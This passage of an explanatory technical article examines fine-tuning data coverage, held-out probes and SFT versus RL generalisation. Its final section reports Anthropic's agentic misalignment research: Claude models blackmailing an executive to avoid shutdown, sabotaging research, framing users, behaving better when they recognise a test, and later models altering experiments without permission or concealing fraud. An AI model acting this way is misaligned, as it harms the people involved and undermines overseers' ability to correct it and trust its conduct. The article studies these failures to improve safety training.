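If fine-tuning only suppressed admissions of ignorance, they should become less common in every model. But the test questions contradict common sense or refer to things that don't exist, while the training questions all had answers. The training data therefore seems to have given the models no occasion to admit ignorance, rather than teaching them not to, and in that case the loss doesn't determine whether they will. However, the paper's combined training set also includes FEVER, a fact-checking dataset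 that allows "not enough info" as an answer. If these models were trained on that combined set, their data did contain something close to an admission of ignorance.

The Countdown study has a cleaner example. Qwen already checked its work and backtracked before any fine-tuning. After SFT on solutions with empty reasoning, it stopped exploring these behaviours during reinforcement learning. The gold responses contained solutions to the puzzles without any checking or backtracking, so this is a small instance of the missing-response gap.

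Removing only some examples of a behaviour is a much weaker change. In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues deleted 1,600 examples expected to strengthen refusal of harmful requests. OLMo2-7B's safety score on HarmBench, a set of such requests, fell only from 84.1% to 82.5%, presumably because plenty of other refusals remained. Replacing the same 1,600 responses with compliant ones lowered the score to 41.6%, and replacing random responses with compliant ones lowered it to 63.1%. Rewriting random responses as refusals had almost no effect (84.4%). In this model, at least, refusal was much easier to weaken than to strengthen.

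A behaviour can fade even when none of the training examples oppose it. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) took models that already refused harmful requests and fine-tuned them on benign agentic tasks, in which a model acts through tools instead of only writing replies. The fine-tuned models were more likely to carry out harmful tasks and less likely to refuse them. Benign tasks give the model no reason to refuse, so every gold response correctly complies, but the models seem to have learned to comply more generally.

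In the same paper, adding a short piece of text to the start of the agent's response made refusals more likely again. This suggests that fine-tuning had weakened the tendency to refuse without erasing the ability. A developer who fine-tunes on narrow data should therefore measure behaviours that the training examples never require, including ones taught at an earlier stage of training.

### Filling the gap without removing the occasions

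The *Beam* report (November 2026) describes building training data by generating synthetic conversations from natural prompts and removing responses that contain guesses. Starting from natural prompts keeps the kinds of request that users make, and generating new conversations lets the developer add behaviours that the original responses lacked.

Filtering out guessed answers wouldn't add any examples of the model asking for clarification. If a developer removed every guessed answer to a vague laptop request without replacing it, the vague requests would disappear from the training data too. The remaining data wouldn't train the model to guess on such requests, but it wouldn't train it to ask either. The developer should therefore replace each removed guess with a response that asks for the missing details, then recount the vague requests and the responses that ask.

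## Held-out probes for telling generalisation from memorisation

If a developer fine-tunes a model on vague laptop requests, with the responses rewritten to ask for missing details, the model will probably ask for details when it gets such requests. It may have learned to ask whenever important details are missing, or something narrower, such as asking whenever a message starts with "Recommend a laptop". It would do well on the training prompts in either case.

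*Generalisation* here means that the model shows the behaviour in situations unlike those in training when the behaviour is suitable, and not when it is unsuitable. *Memorisation* means that the model shows it only on training prompts or on prompts that share their surface features, such as their wording. A *held-out probe* is a test prompt that the developer keeps out of training and differs from the training data in a known way.

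### A ladder of probes

Probes tell the developer most when they move away from the training data in steps:

1. Training prompts. If the model doesn't ask here, it hasn't learned the behaviour at all.
2. Unseen prompts from the same source, such as laptop requests from the same website.
3. Paraphrases, which keep the topic but change the wording: "My old computer died and I need a new one."
4. New topics: "Where should we go on holiday?"
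5. New formats, where the request comes up late in a long conversation, or the model can place an order as well as reply.

To catch a model that always asks a clarifying question, the developer also needs *negative probes*, on which asking would be wrong. "What is the capital of France?" is a poor one, because hardly any model would ask. "Recommend a laptop under £600 for office work" is better, because it has the familiar opening but leaves out nothing important.

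Published tests of clarifying questions seldom reach the higher rungs of this ladder. In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, SFT raised the share of ambiguous turns on which the model took the right action from almost zero to 0.68 for a Llama model and 0.71 for a Qwen model. Accuracy on unambiguous turns fell by only 0.01 and 0.02, so both models passed the negative test. Zhang, Bao and colleagues reached only the second rung, because they tested their trained model on requests from the same source as the training data. R-Tuning went further by testing refusals on kinds of question absent from most of its training data.

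### Splitting by family

A developer might generate 1,000 vague requests from 50 templates, with 20 variants of each, and hold out a random tenth. A typical held-out prompt would have about 17 variants of its template in the training set, so the model could do well by recognising the template.

It is safer to hold out whole families, so that all variants of a template fall on the same side of the split. A family can also be a group of prompts that share a source conversation, a user or an original request that was rewritten several times. Holding out five templates would give 100 test prompts but only about five independent scenarios, so many small families are better than a few large ones.

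The conclusion can depend on which family of test cases is held out. In *Checking HATECHECK*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, as a classifier on 3,728 test cases for hate speech detectors. The cases cover 29 specific abilities, such as recognising hate in a negated positive statement, grouped into 11 broader classes, such as negation, and they target seven identity groups. Fine-tuning improved accuracy most on held-out identity groups and somewhat less on held-out abilities. On held-out classes, accuracy fell slightly, by an amount that chance could explain.

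The groups were easy because the same templates produced the cases for every group, with only the name changed. Replacing "laptop" with "tablet" in the training templates would be a similarly weak test of new topics.

A simple classifier can help find surface cues before training. Khebour and Krishnaswamy trained one on short word sequences to distinguish their synthetic shopping dialogues from real ones. It scored between 0.59 and 0.63, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.50 to 0.57 for two random halves of the real dialogues. A developer could train such a classifier to separate vague requests from complete ones. It could reasonably rely on prices and purposes, but if it relied on greetings or the word "recommend", the language model could learn the same shortcut.

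### Comparison models and unseen probes

The developer should also run every probe on the original model and on a control, which is a copy of the original fine-tuned for just as long on neutral data. If the original asks questions on 5% of new topics and both the control and the taught model ask them on 15%, the questions added to the training data probably didn't cause the increase.

The neutral data used to train the control should contain no situations where the behaviour would be appropriate. If it included vague requests answered directly, the control would learn to ask fewer clarifying questions, which would make the taught model look better by comparison.

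Probes also become less useful as developers act on their results. A developer who sees that the model fails on holiday requests will probably add some to the training data, and holidays will no longer be a new topic. Anthropic faced a version of this problem when it trained Claude on prompts close to its own evaluation.

Choosing among versions of the data by their test results inflates the chosen version's result, even if the developer adds no examples. Suppose ten versions all have a true rate of 40% on paraphrases, and the developer tests each on 100 prompts. Chance moves each result by about 5 points, so the best of the ten will average 47% or 48% if the errors are independent. The developer can avoid this bias by keeping a final set of families that nobody looks at until the data are finished. Khebour and Krishnaswamy did something similar, using one split of their real dialogues during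 development and another for the final test.

### Reading an invented result

The figures in this table are invented. Each is the percentage of 200 prompts on which the model asks a clarifying question.

| Probe | Original | Neutral control | Taught to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | 4 | 3 | 98 |
| Unseen, same source | 4 | 2 | 95 |
| Paraphrases | 5 | 4 | 40 |
| New topics | 6 | 5 | 8 |
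| New formats | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Negative probes | 2 | 2 | 35 |

The small drop from 98% to 95% shows that the model hasn't just memorised individual messages. A random split would measure only this drop, so the developer would report a success.

The paraphrases leave out the same details as the training prompts, so the fall to 40% must come from the wording. Reading the responses would help, because a 40% average could mean that the model asks on nearly every paraphrase with "laptop" and almost none with "computer". On new topics, the taught model is 3 points above the control, with a margin of error of nearly 5 points, so there is no good evidence that it learned anything about them.

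The 35% rate on negative probes is overuse. If the familiar opening alone decided the response, this rate would be close to 95%, so the missing details must have some influence. Testing complete requests with unfamiliar wording would show how much of the overuse comes from the opening. A rate near 2% on those would mean the opening is responsible. If users sent equal numbers of vague and complete requests in the familiar wording, 35 of every 130 questions, or 27%, would be unnecessary.

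The model has learned a cue and overuses the behaviour when the cue appears. More examples of the same kind would not fix this. The developer should vary the wording and topics of the vague requests, add complete requests that open in the same way but get direct answers, and then test on new probes.

### When the cue is an instruction

A cue can also be part of the instructions. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they removed the instruction from every test prompt, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

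This is surprising, because the other half of the training prompts also lacked such an instruction. The training method may explain it. The rest of the paper uses reinforcement learning, which would have had no "I don't know" responses to reinforce on those prompts if the model never gave them without being told to. SFT could avoid this problem by including the refusals in the gold responses.

The paper describes the experiment in one paragraph, which says only that the model was "fine-tuned" and gives no rate for the original model without the instruction. The zero could therefore mean that training removed the behaviour or never added it. Wang and colleagues recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt when people use the model. That may well work, but developers who do this should test with and without the instruction, since another company might write a different system prompt.

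In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models trained on a mixture containing only 5% insecure code still misbehaved when asked to format their responses as Python strings, a format that resembled the training data. Similar models can look fine on standard tests, so probes for unwanted behaviour should include prompts close to the training data as well as distant ones.

Test results on one topic can also be a poor predictor of results on another. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on well-behaved examples sometimes made models behave worse, mainly on tests of the same subject. Llama-3.2-3B's rate of bad behaviour on privacy tests was 31.2% after training on privacy examples and 13% after training on safety examples. A developer who tested only other subjects would have missed most of the worsening.

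### Holding out whole classes of test

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, extended their hate speech experiment to three other tasks. Their method, BeLUGA, trains a model on some behavioural tests, then evaluates it on new examples of the same abilities, on unseen abilities, and on entire unseen classes of abilities. The models are again versions of BERT, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but few later studies separate these three levels of generalisation as clearly.

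The table shows scores for models trained first on ordinary data and then on a mixture of ordinary data and behavioural tests. Each score combines the pass rate on those tests with performance on ordinary data, so a model can't score well by sacrificing one for the other.

| Task | No behavioural training | Same abilities | Held-out abilities | Held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 72.9 | 93.9 | 90.0 | 80.4 |
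| Paraphrase identification | 74.7 | 94.3 | 79.2 | 75.9 |
| Reading comprehension | 67.6 | 89.8 | 68.2 | 63.5 |

On the abilities seen in training, all three tasks improved by about 20 points. On held-out classes, sentiment kept about a third of the gain, paraphrase identification kept almost none, and reading comprehension fell below the score of the model with no behavioural training. Testing only on familiar abilities would have made the three results look equally good.

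Some of the failures came from sentences that look alike but need opposite answers. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?" are the same question, but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" and "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?" are different ones. A model that had seen only one of these patterns in training tended to apply its answer to the other, and did worse than a model that had seen neither. Vague and complete laptop requests can look just as similar, so training only on the vague ones risks the same mistake.

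One group of sentiment tests checks only how a prediction changes when the text changes, so a model can pass many of them by always giving the same answer. A model trained on these tests alone learned a different fixed answer for each kind of text, an extreme case of overuse. It labelled 95% of ordinary film reviews negative, although only 47% were, and 0.3% of simple test sentences negative, although 43% were. A developer who checked for overuse in only one format could miss a similar problem.

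### How the measure changes the verdict

The developer also has to choose what to measure on each prompt. Fan, Zhuang and Li (2026), in *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts*, show how much this can matter for memorisation in the literal sense of reproducing training text. (Their "probes" are measures, not test prompts.) They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reproduce secret strings, fine-tuned it further on data without the strings, and measured what it still remembered in three ways:

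- the average loss on the first 20 tokens of the response
- the average loss on the 13 tokens of the secret itself
- whether the model's most likely response contained the exact string

In one case, the loss on the first 20 tokens hardly changed, but exact recall fell from 100% to 88% because the damage was in the secret's last token, which lay outside those 20. In another, the same loss rose, but about 99% of the rise came from the introductory words, and the model still recalled every secret. In a third, the loss fell, which would suggest better recall, but the model couldn't reproduce any of the strings.

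Fan and colleagues picked these three cases after seeing the results, and two smaller models did not show the same pattern. The cases show that the measures can disagree, but not how often. The team recommends using several measures and including decoys, such as a wrong secret in the right format, to check whether a change is specific to the real secret.

A judge that reads only the first sentence of a reply would miss a clarifying question placed after a polite introduction. A falling loss on the gold questions might show only that the model has learned their usual opening, "Happy to help!" A useful decoy would have the same opening but ask for something the user has already said. If the decoy's loss falls as much as the gold question's, the model has learned the style without learning what to ask.

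### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) argue roughly that SFT tends to teach cues while reinforcement learning (RL) teaches rules, which would give developers a good reason to prefer RL. They used two tasks, each in a text version and a version with images. In a card game, the model must combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model follows directions through city streets, expressing its moves in words such as "north" and "southeast" in training, and "left" and "slightly right" in the test. The prompt states the rule each time.

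The table gives the percentage of successes under the new rule (for navigation, of correct steps). The model was Llama-3.2-Vision-11B.

| Task | Start | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

SFT made all four results worse, and RL improved all four. But RL added only three or four points in the card game, where the model still failed on about 85% of hands, so the evidence for the title's claim that RL generalises comes largely from navigation. Chu and colleagues define memorisation as producing near-exact copies of training examples, but this test measures failure under a changed rule, which can have other causes. They also say that RL needed SFT first to stabilise the model's output format.

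### Varied prompts and worked reasoning

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the collapse and looked for its cause. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Sokoban training used the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", and the test prompts renamed them, for example as numbers.

Lin and colleagues' most useful test gave the model the new names but accepted only the old ones. Qwen2.5-7B scored 93% on this test and 0% when it had to use the new names. It could still solve the puzzles but ignored the renaming. The researchers suggest that, because the instructions never changed during training, the model learned to treat them as irrelevant.

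To test this, they gave the moves random names in every training example. They also tried adding worked reasoning to the gold responses. These are Qwen's results on Sokoban, as percentages averaged over three sets of new names and three kinds of harder puzzle:

| Training | Original puzzles | New names | Harder puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98 | 0 | 39 |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91 | 88 | 32 |
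| SFT, worked reasoning | 100 | 58 | 46 |
| SFT, both | 100 | 98 | 57 |
| RL after brief SFT | 90 | 67 | 27 |

Varied prompts solved the naming problem but did not improve performance on harder puzzles. They also barely helped on Chu and colleagues' original card-game test, in which face cards are worth 11, 12 and 13. Qwen scored 6% with plain SFT and 7% with varied prompts. Adding worked reasoning to the varied prompts raised the score to 89%, compared with 80% for RL.

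In their reply, Lin and colleagues concede that ordinary SFT on fixed prompts fails as Chu and colleagues described. They tested only two tasks and two models, and the worked reasoning came from a model trained with RL. They also chose each method's best checkpoint using the same scores they report, including those on the new rules, so none of these probes was truly unseen.

### Longer training and stronger models

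Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained models on 20,480 maths problems with long worked reasoning and tested them on other subjects. (A different Ren wrote *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*.) After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B had improved at maths but gained little on some other tests and got worse at following instructions. After eight passes, it was better than the original model on all of these. Its score rose from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming and from 64.2% to 68.9% on following instructions.

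Results depended heavily on the data and the model. Replacing the reasoning with short human solutions of mixed quality lowered the instruction-following score to 52.8%. A 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or nothing from the good data. Another large model, InternLM2.5-20B, got worse at following instructions even after full training on the good data.

Ren and colleagues concede that short training, poor data or a weak model can produce the failures that earlier studies found. They also found that training on solutions with long reasoning made all three models they tested for safety more likely to comply with harmful requests, much more so than training on the same solutions without the reasoning. The maths problems gave the models no occasion to refuse, so refusal is another behaviour that changed even though the data did not cover it. SFT beat RL on reasoning tests in the team's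 own comparison, but they say this doesn't establish a general advantage.

### Where the responses come from, and how many there are

RL often trains on far more responses than SFT does. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that their RL method generated eight responses to each maths problem, while the usual SFT comparison has one correct response per problem. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with both methods and tested it on twelve kinds of reasoning outside maths.

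RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT with one response per problem generalised worse. Training SFT on the same number of correct responses as RL, about 39,000, brought it close to RL. Adding about 98,000 incorrect responses, to match all those used in RL training, made the two roughly equal. Hou and colleagues suggest that incorrect responses still contain useful steps.

The source of the responses mattered too. Responses from the RL-trained version of the same model worked better than responses from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and a mixture of the two worked best. SFT did better than RL when it used the full number of responses, with 10% from Qwen3-14B.

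This reply's results are the closest to those of Chu and colleagues, since SFT with the usual amount of data did generalise worse. Its best data also came mostly from a model that had already been through RL, so RL contributed to its best results. Some of the gap may be due to answer format. The model trained on Qwen3-14B's responses scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. That is far below chance, so the model may have been answering in a form that the scoring program couldn't read.

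### From card games to conversation

A program can check the answers to all of these tasks. Whether to ask about a budget depends on what the user wants, and people disagree about it, so SFT and RL scores on card games are weak evidence about which would teach clarifying questions better.

Lin and colleagues' explanation is more relevant. Their models ignored the part of the prompt that never varied in training. If every laptop request in the training data is vague, the model can likewise fit the data without checking whether anything is missing. That would produce the overuse in the invented table. If the data also includes complete requests with direct answers, the model has to check in order to fit it. Renaming the moves in Sokoban had a similar effect. Khebour and Krishnaswamy's data had this mixture, and their SFT model learned to ask only when it needed to.

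The closest comparison is *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025), where models could question a user before writing something for them. Qwen-2.5 scored 0.50 before training, 0.46 after SFT on synthetic conversations and 0.65 after RL. GPT-4o also dropped slightly after SFT on synthetic conversations, from 0.51 to 0.47, but reached 0.57 when trained on real meetings and brainstorming sessions. The source of the examples seems to matter here as well. The scores rate the finished writing, so a model could ask sensible questions and still lose points by using the answers badly.

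*When and What to Ask* found another drawback of SFT. Training on clarification dialogues improved results on the paper's own test of clarifying questions but could lower scores elsewhere, notably on HealthBench, a test of responses to health questions. A developer should therefore include some ordinary tasks among the probes, even ones unrelated to asking questions.

RL can also teach a model to rely on cues. The models that Wang and colleagues describe mostly learned through RL, and the one they tested without its instruction never admitted ignorance. The probes therefore have to vary whatever stayed the same in training, whichever method a developer uses.

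## Anthropic's chat-only safety training and the agentic tests Claude 4 failed

In 2025, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in a test that gave them tools and a job at a fictional company. Nearly all of their safety training had consisted of ordinary chat. Kutasov and colleagues investigated the failure for Anthropic and concluded that the training data lacked this kind of setting entirely. They tried several ways to fill the gap. Training on scenarios much like the test improved the test result but did little to improve the model's behaviour elsewhere.

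### The test and the training data

In the best-known scenario, the model learns from a company's email that the company plans to shut it down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. It can try to prevent the shutdown by threatening to reveal the affair. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 made this threat in up to 96% of runs. Models from other developers also made it. In two later scenarios, the model can sabotage a rival AI's research or frame a user for a serious crime. Researchers call such scenarios honeypots because each contains a tempting opportunity to misbehave.

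Claude 4's safety training relied mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the model for responses people prefer. The vast majority of the data was chat without tools, which had been enough while people used the models mostly for chat. Sorting the data by setting, the first check in the earlier diagnostic table, would probably have revealed the shortage of tool-use data before anyone ran the agentic tests.

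### Three possible causes

Kutasov and colleagues began with three explanations for the blackmail:

- The safety training accidentally encouraged it.
- Some other part of training, such as the part that teaches capabilities, generalised badly.
- The safety training didn't cover situations like these, so the model fell back on its pretraining prior.

They now think the third cause is largely responsible. On this account, the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way such stories usually go. Its training data includes plenty of science fiction in which the AI behaves badly.

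In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". The name should have made little difference if training had simply made the model ruthless. The result suggests that safety training had taught the model how Claude behaves, and that some of this carried over to the new setting when the prompt used that name. Even then, the model misbehaved fairly often.

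A baseline from a later experiment also supports the third explanation. Kutasov and colleagues took a base model, fresh from pretraining, and fine-tuned it on a small, generic set of chats. It chose blackmail in over 60% of runs, so the behaviour can appear without any reinforcement learning on that model. (The chats did come from a production training run, so they may have carried over some of its effects.)

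The evidence against the other two explanations is uneven. When Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its post-training on a smaller model, the misalignment rate fell slightly and soon levelled off. If the safety rewards had encouraged blackmail, the rate should have risen. But this run concentrated on safety data, so it hardly tested whether capability training was to blame. In their shorter account, Kutasov and colleagues list only misaligned rewards and the pretrained model as explanations.

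They also point out that better safety data reduced the misbehaviour. This is weaker evidence about the cause, because better data could reduce blackmail regardless of what produced it.

Most of the experiments use SFT, although the original data were for RLHF. The argument about coverage applies to both, since the reward and the SFT loss each affect only the situations that training includes. Kutasov and colleagues chose SFT because it let them try many datasets quickly. They say the same prompts had similar effects in reinforcement learning but give no figures. Many of the experiments also start from the finished Sonnet 4, so they show what repairs the behaviour, which may differ from what would have prevented it.

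### Training on scenarios like the test

The team first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios structured like the test, each giving the AI a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They collected the model's responses and used a judge to select about 10,000 transcripts in which it did not take the unethical option. SFT on these transcripts reduced Sonnet 4's average misalignment rate across the three test scenarios only from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the preference model from RLHF worked even less well.

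The two-option model from the theory section predicts a much larger drop, because every gold response declined to misbehave. But the real transcripts averaged about 3,000 tokens, and only a small part of each would have expressed that decision. The model being trained had also written the responses itself, so most of the text was already likely and training had little to change.

A different explanation, from Kutasov and colleagues, is that the transcripts showed the right action but not the reasons for it. In one published example, an AI that assesses ship repairs writes at length about vessel safety and a rival system's shortcuts, then briefly rejects sabotage.

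To get responses with more ethical reasoning, the team added instructions to the system prompt, such as telling the model to oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They removed the instructions before training so the model would learn to respond this way without them. The best version cut the misalignment rate to about 3%. Increasing the data from roughly 30 million tokens to 85 million lowered it to about 1%. The comparison between datasets gave similar results when each had exactly 8,000 transcripts.

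All these models ran without a hidden reasoning stage, so "reasoning" here means the explanation in the response itself. The instructions could have changed other things, such as the tone of the responses or which scenarios passed the filter. The experiment therefore shows that the new responses were better training data, but not that the reasons were the cause.

In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested the idea on a simpler behaviour. They trained Qwen3-4B to put its final answers to maths questions in a box, then asked it about other subjects. It boxed only 10.3% of those answers. When every training response began by stating that the model always boxes its final answer, it boxed 94.5%.

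"I always box my answers" is a rule more than a reason, and much of this gain may have little to do with the sentence's content. Replacing it with "This is one question from a larger set of problems" still produced boxes in 62.5% of the answers, which de la Fuente and Conmy don't explain. Other irrelevant sentences had smaller effects, down to 21.5%.

Their test of concern for animals is closer to Anthropic's experiment. One version of the training responses gave moral reasons for a recommendation, and another gave practical reasons for the same recommendation. The model trained on the moral reasons showed more concern for animals on new prompts. In this case the kind of reason did matter, but the judge scored expressions of concern, and the responses with moral reasons contained more of them.

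### Advice to users who face a dilemma

In the most efficient dataset, users asked for advice about their own dilemmas, in which they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight. The AI itself faced no such temptation. In a randomly chosen example, someone who protects a power grid from cyberattacks asks how far automated defences should go without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold and explains what the company should consider and who should decide.

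Just 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as the 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios.

| Training data for Sonnet 4 | Average misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, model declines | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, model reasons about its values | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much data | about 1% |
| Advice to users | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without revised prompts | 2% |
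| Advice to users, without rewritten responses | 19% |

The last two rows show the results of leaving out steps in producing the data. Claude drafted the prompts and revised them to sound more realistic. It also drafted the responses, then rewrote each one after reading the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. Skipping the revision of the prompts made no clear difference, but skipping the rewriting of the responses removed nearly all of the benefit.

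Training on ethical dilemmas was therefore not enough. The draft responses already came from a model with instructions based on the constitution, and a similar technique had reduced the rate to 3% on the test-like scenarios. Data less like the test may need better responses to have the same effect, but the two datasets differ in too many ways to be sure.

The result also complicates the idea of a missing setting, because plain chat about other people's dilemmas fixed most of a problem that appeared when the model acted through tools. So a developer whose model buys laptops through an ordering system without asking about the budget may not need thousands of ordering transcripts. Chat responses that explain why the budget matters might help too. However, Kutasov and colleagues tested only behaviours like blackmail, which are very different from asking clarifying questions.

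### Changing the prior with documents and stories

If the model was falling back on its pretraining prior, changing that prior should change its behaviour even with the same SFT data. To test this, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about AIs that follow the constitution, then fine-tuned it on generic chats. They fine-tuned a comparison model on the same chats without the stories. Training on the stories significantly reduced misalignment on the honeypot tests, although the team had not asked for stories about blackmail or anything like the test scenarios.

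A larger collection added articles, podcast transcripts and other documents about the constitution. With a strong emphasis on positive stories, it reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This result covers only blackmail and starts from a less-trained model, so we can't compare it directly with the drop from 22% in the table. It is still a fairly direct test of the prior, because the documents came before the chats and contained no chat-format demonstrations.

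A model might learn to recite the constitution without following it. Kutasov and colleagues checked for this by comparing models trained on different document sets. The models that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and chose blackmail less often. They take this as evidence that the models had partly absorbed the content. But models trained on more documents would probably improve on all of these measures, so the correlation doesn't show that knowing the constitution caused the better behaviour.

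The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. This gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, so the problem behind the name experiment remained, at least in part.

The team then checked whether the improvement would survive reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a smaller model, one without the documents and three with them, and trained each in environments that rewarded harmless behaviour. The versions that had behaved better before this training still did afterwards. This was an easy test, because the environments encouraged the behaviour the team wanted to preserve.

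De la Fuente and Conmy tested the harder case, in which a model is later trained on unrelated material. They used two versions of Qwen3-32B, another open model from Alibaba, that other researchers had trained to behave better in agentic tests. The version trained with SFT alone lost 88% of its improvement at its worst point, while the version that had first learned from documents lost 39%. Each was run only once, but the difference is large.

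Findings from other studies differ on how far the pretraining prior affects later behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding more positive text about AI to pretraining improved scores on alignment tests, and that the benefit lasted through SFT and DPO. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested documents from that study on three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy received 340 million tokens about AIs that behave well, another the same amount about AIs that behave badly, and the third neither. All three then received reasoning training but no safety training.

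On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copies ranked as expected. On agentic tests, their average scores did not differ significantly. On a version of the blackmail test, the copy trained on documents about well-behaved AIs did better than the one trained on documents about badly behaved AIs, but both did better than the copy trained on no documents. If models imitated the AIs in their training documents, stories of bad behaviour should have made blackmail more common. OpenAI suggests that any documents about how AIs behave may make alignment more salient to the model.

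OpenAI's documents described AIs choosing between a good and a bad action, whereas many of Anthropic's explained the character it wanted Claude to have. Anthropic also then trained its models on chats written by a safety-trained assistant. Either difference might explain Anthropic's better results. Changing the prior can evidently help, but a developer can't assume that any given collection of positive stories will do it.

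### Tools that the model never used

The most direct test of whether the missing agentic setting mattered used reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues started with environments in which users made harmful requests or tried to get around the model's safeguards. To some of these they added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts, without changing the users' messages. The environments still didn't resemble the honeypots very closely, because the tools were never useful for the request and every conversation included a user.

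Mixing in the altered environments made the model improve faster on the honeypot tests. The team calls the effect small but significant in the results section, but says in the introduction that it substantially reduced misalignment. The team added tool descriptions and lengthened the system prompts at the same time, so the longer prompts could account for some of the effect. Tool descriptions are easy to add, so the method may be worthwhile even if the effect is modest. But the experiment is only limited evidence that the absence of tools in particular caused the original failure.

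### The cost of training close to the test

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on the test-like scenarios. After this training, Sonnet 4.5 did extremely well on the original test and its two additions. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that the model took a deceptive action on only two of about 52,000 prompts, though the prompts were variations on a few kinds of scenario.

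The experimental versions of Sonnet 4 show why such a score can mislead. Anthropic tests its models with an automated audit, in which another model puts them in a wide range of simulated situations. Training on test-like scenarios sharply reduced misalignment on the honeypots but did not improve audit results as much. The model trained on advice had the best overall audit score, despite having far less training data.

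The released models fit the same pattern. Sonnet 4.5 almost never chose blackmail, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which was trained on advice-style data and no test-like scenarios. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker than the one between versions of Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4.5 also behaved better than earlier Claude models on many parts of the audit, presumably because of its other training.

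A second possible drawback of training on test-like scenarios is that it made the model better at recognising tests. On 100 scenarios very similar to its training data, Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, but it wrote that the situation looked like a test more than 80% of the time. When Anthropic suppressed patterns of internal activity that seemed to represent being in a test, misbehaviour stayed at zero or rose to as much as 8–9%, depending on the pattern, compared with about 11% for Sonnet 4. Suppressing random patterns had no such effect.

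Suspicion therefore seems to explain some of the improvement on these scenarios. It can't explain all of the improvement, because the same suppression never produced misbehaviour on a set of scenarios about financial crime and caused only a little on the research-sabotage test.

Anthropic removed the test-like scenarios from the training of Opus 4.5, along with other data that it thought made the model more suspicious. The *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 says that an early version voiced suspicion less often, but the final model did so about as often as Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic thinks this is partly because it trained Opus 4.5 to consider the motives behind users' requests. The advice data could therefore have a similar side effect to the data they replaced.

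Suppressing the suspicion had less effect on Opus 4.5. Its blackmail rate rose only slightly, and its results on the other two honeypot tests did not change. Even so, Anthropic no longer treats these tests as its main evidence about agentic misalignment. Kutasov and colleagues report that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5 was trained on data close to that test, so the later models' scores are better evidence of generalisation, though a model that recognises the test may behave differently outside it.

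### Evidence from outside the original tests

Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models with its own tests, and Claude wrote most of the training data. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and mid-sized models, and they say they don't fully understand why some of the methods work. For example, training on documents taught models the constitution better than training on chats containing the same information, and they have only a hypothesis about why. Another developer with a different base model might get different results.

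OpenAI has found broad generalisation with a different method, reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded a model for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The model improved on dozens of tests, including some on subjects outside its training. This supports the claim that good behaviour can spread beyond the training data, but it doesn't test Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail.

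New scenarios have continued to expose failures. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested newer models from six developers, including several Claude models released after Haiku 4.5. Agents interfered with research they objected to, helped users conceal fraud and mislabelled transcripts. Some of the Claude models blocked or altered an experiment without permission, though they told the team what they had done. The researchers searched for failures and adjusted their scenarios to particular models, so the rates they report are not estimates of how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

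## Behaviours that appear without a single training example

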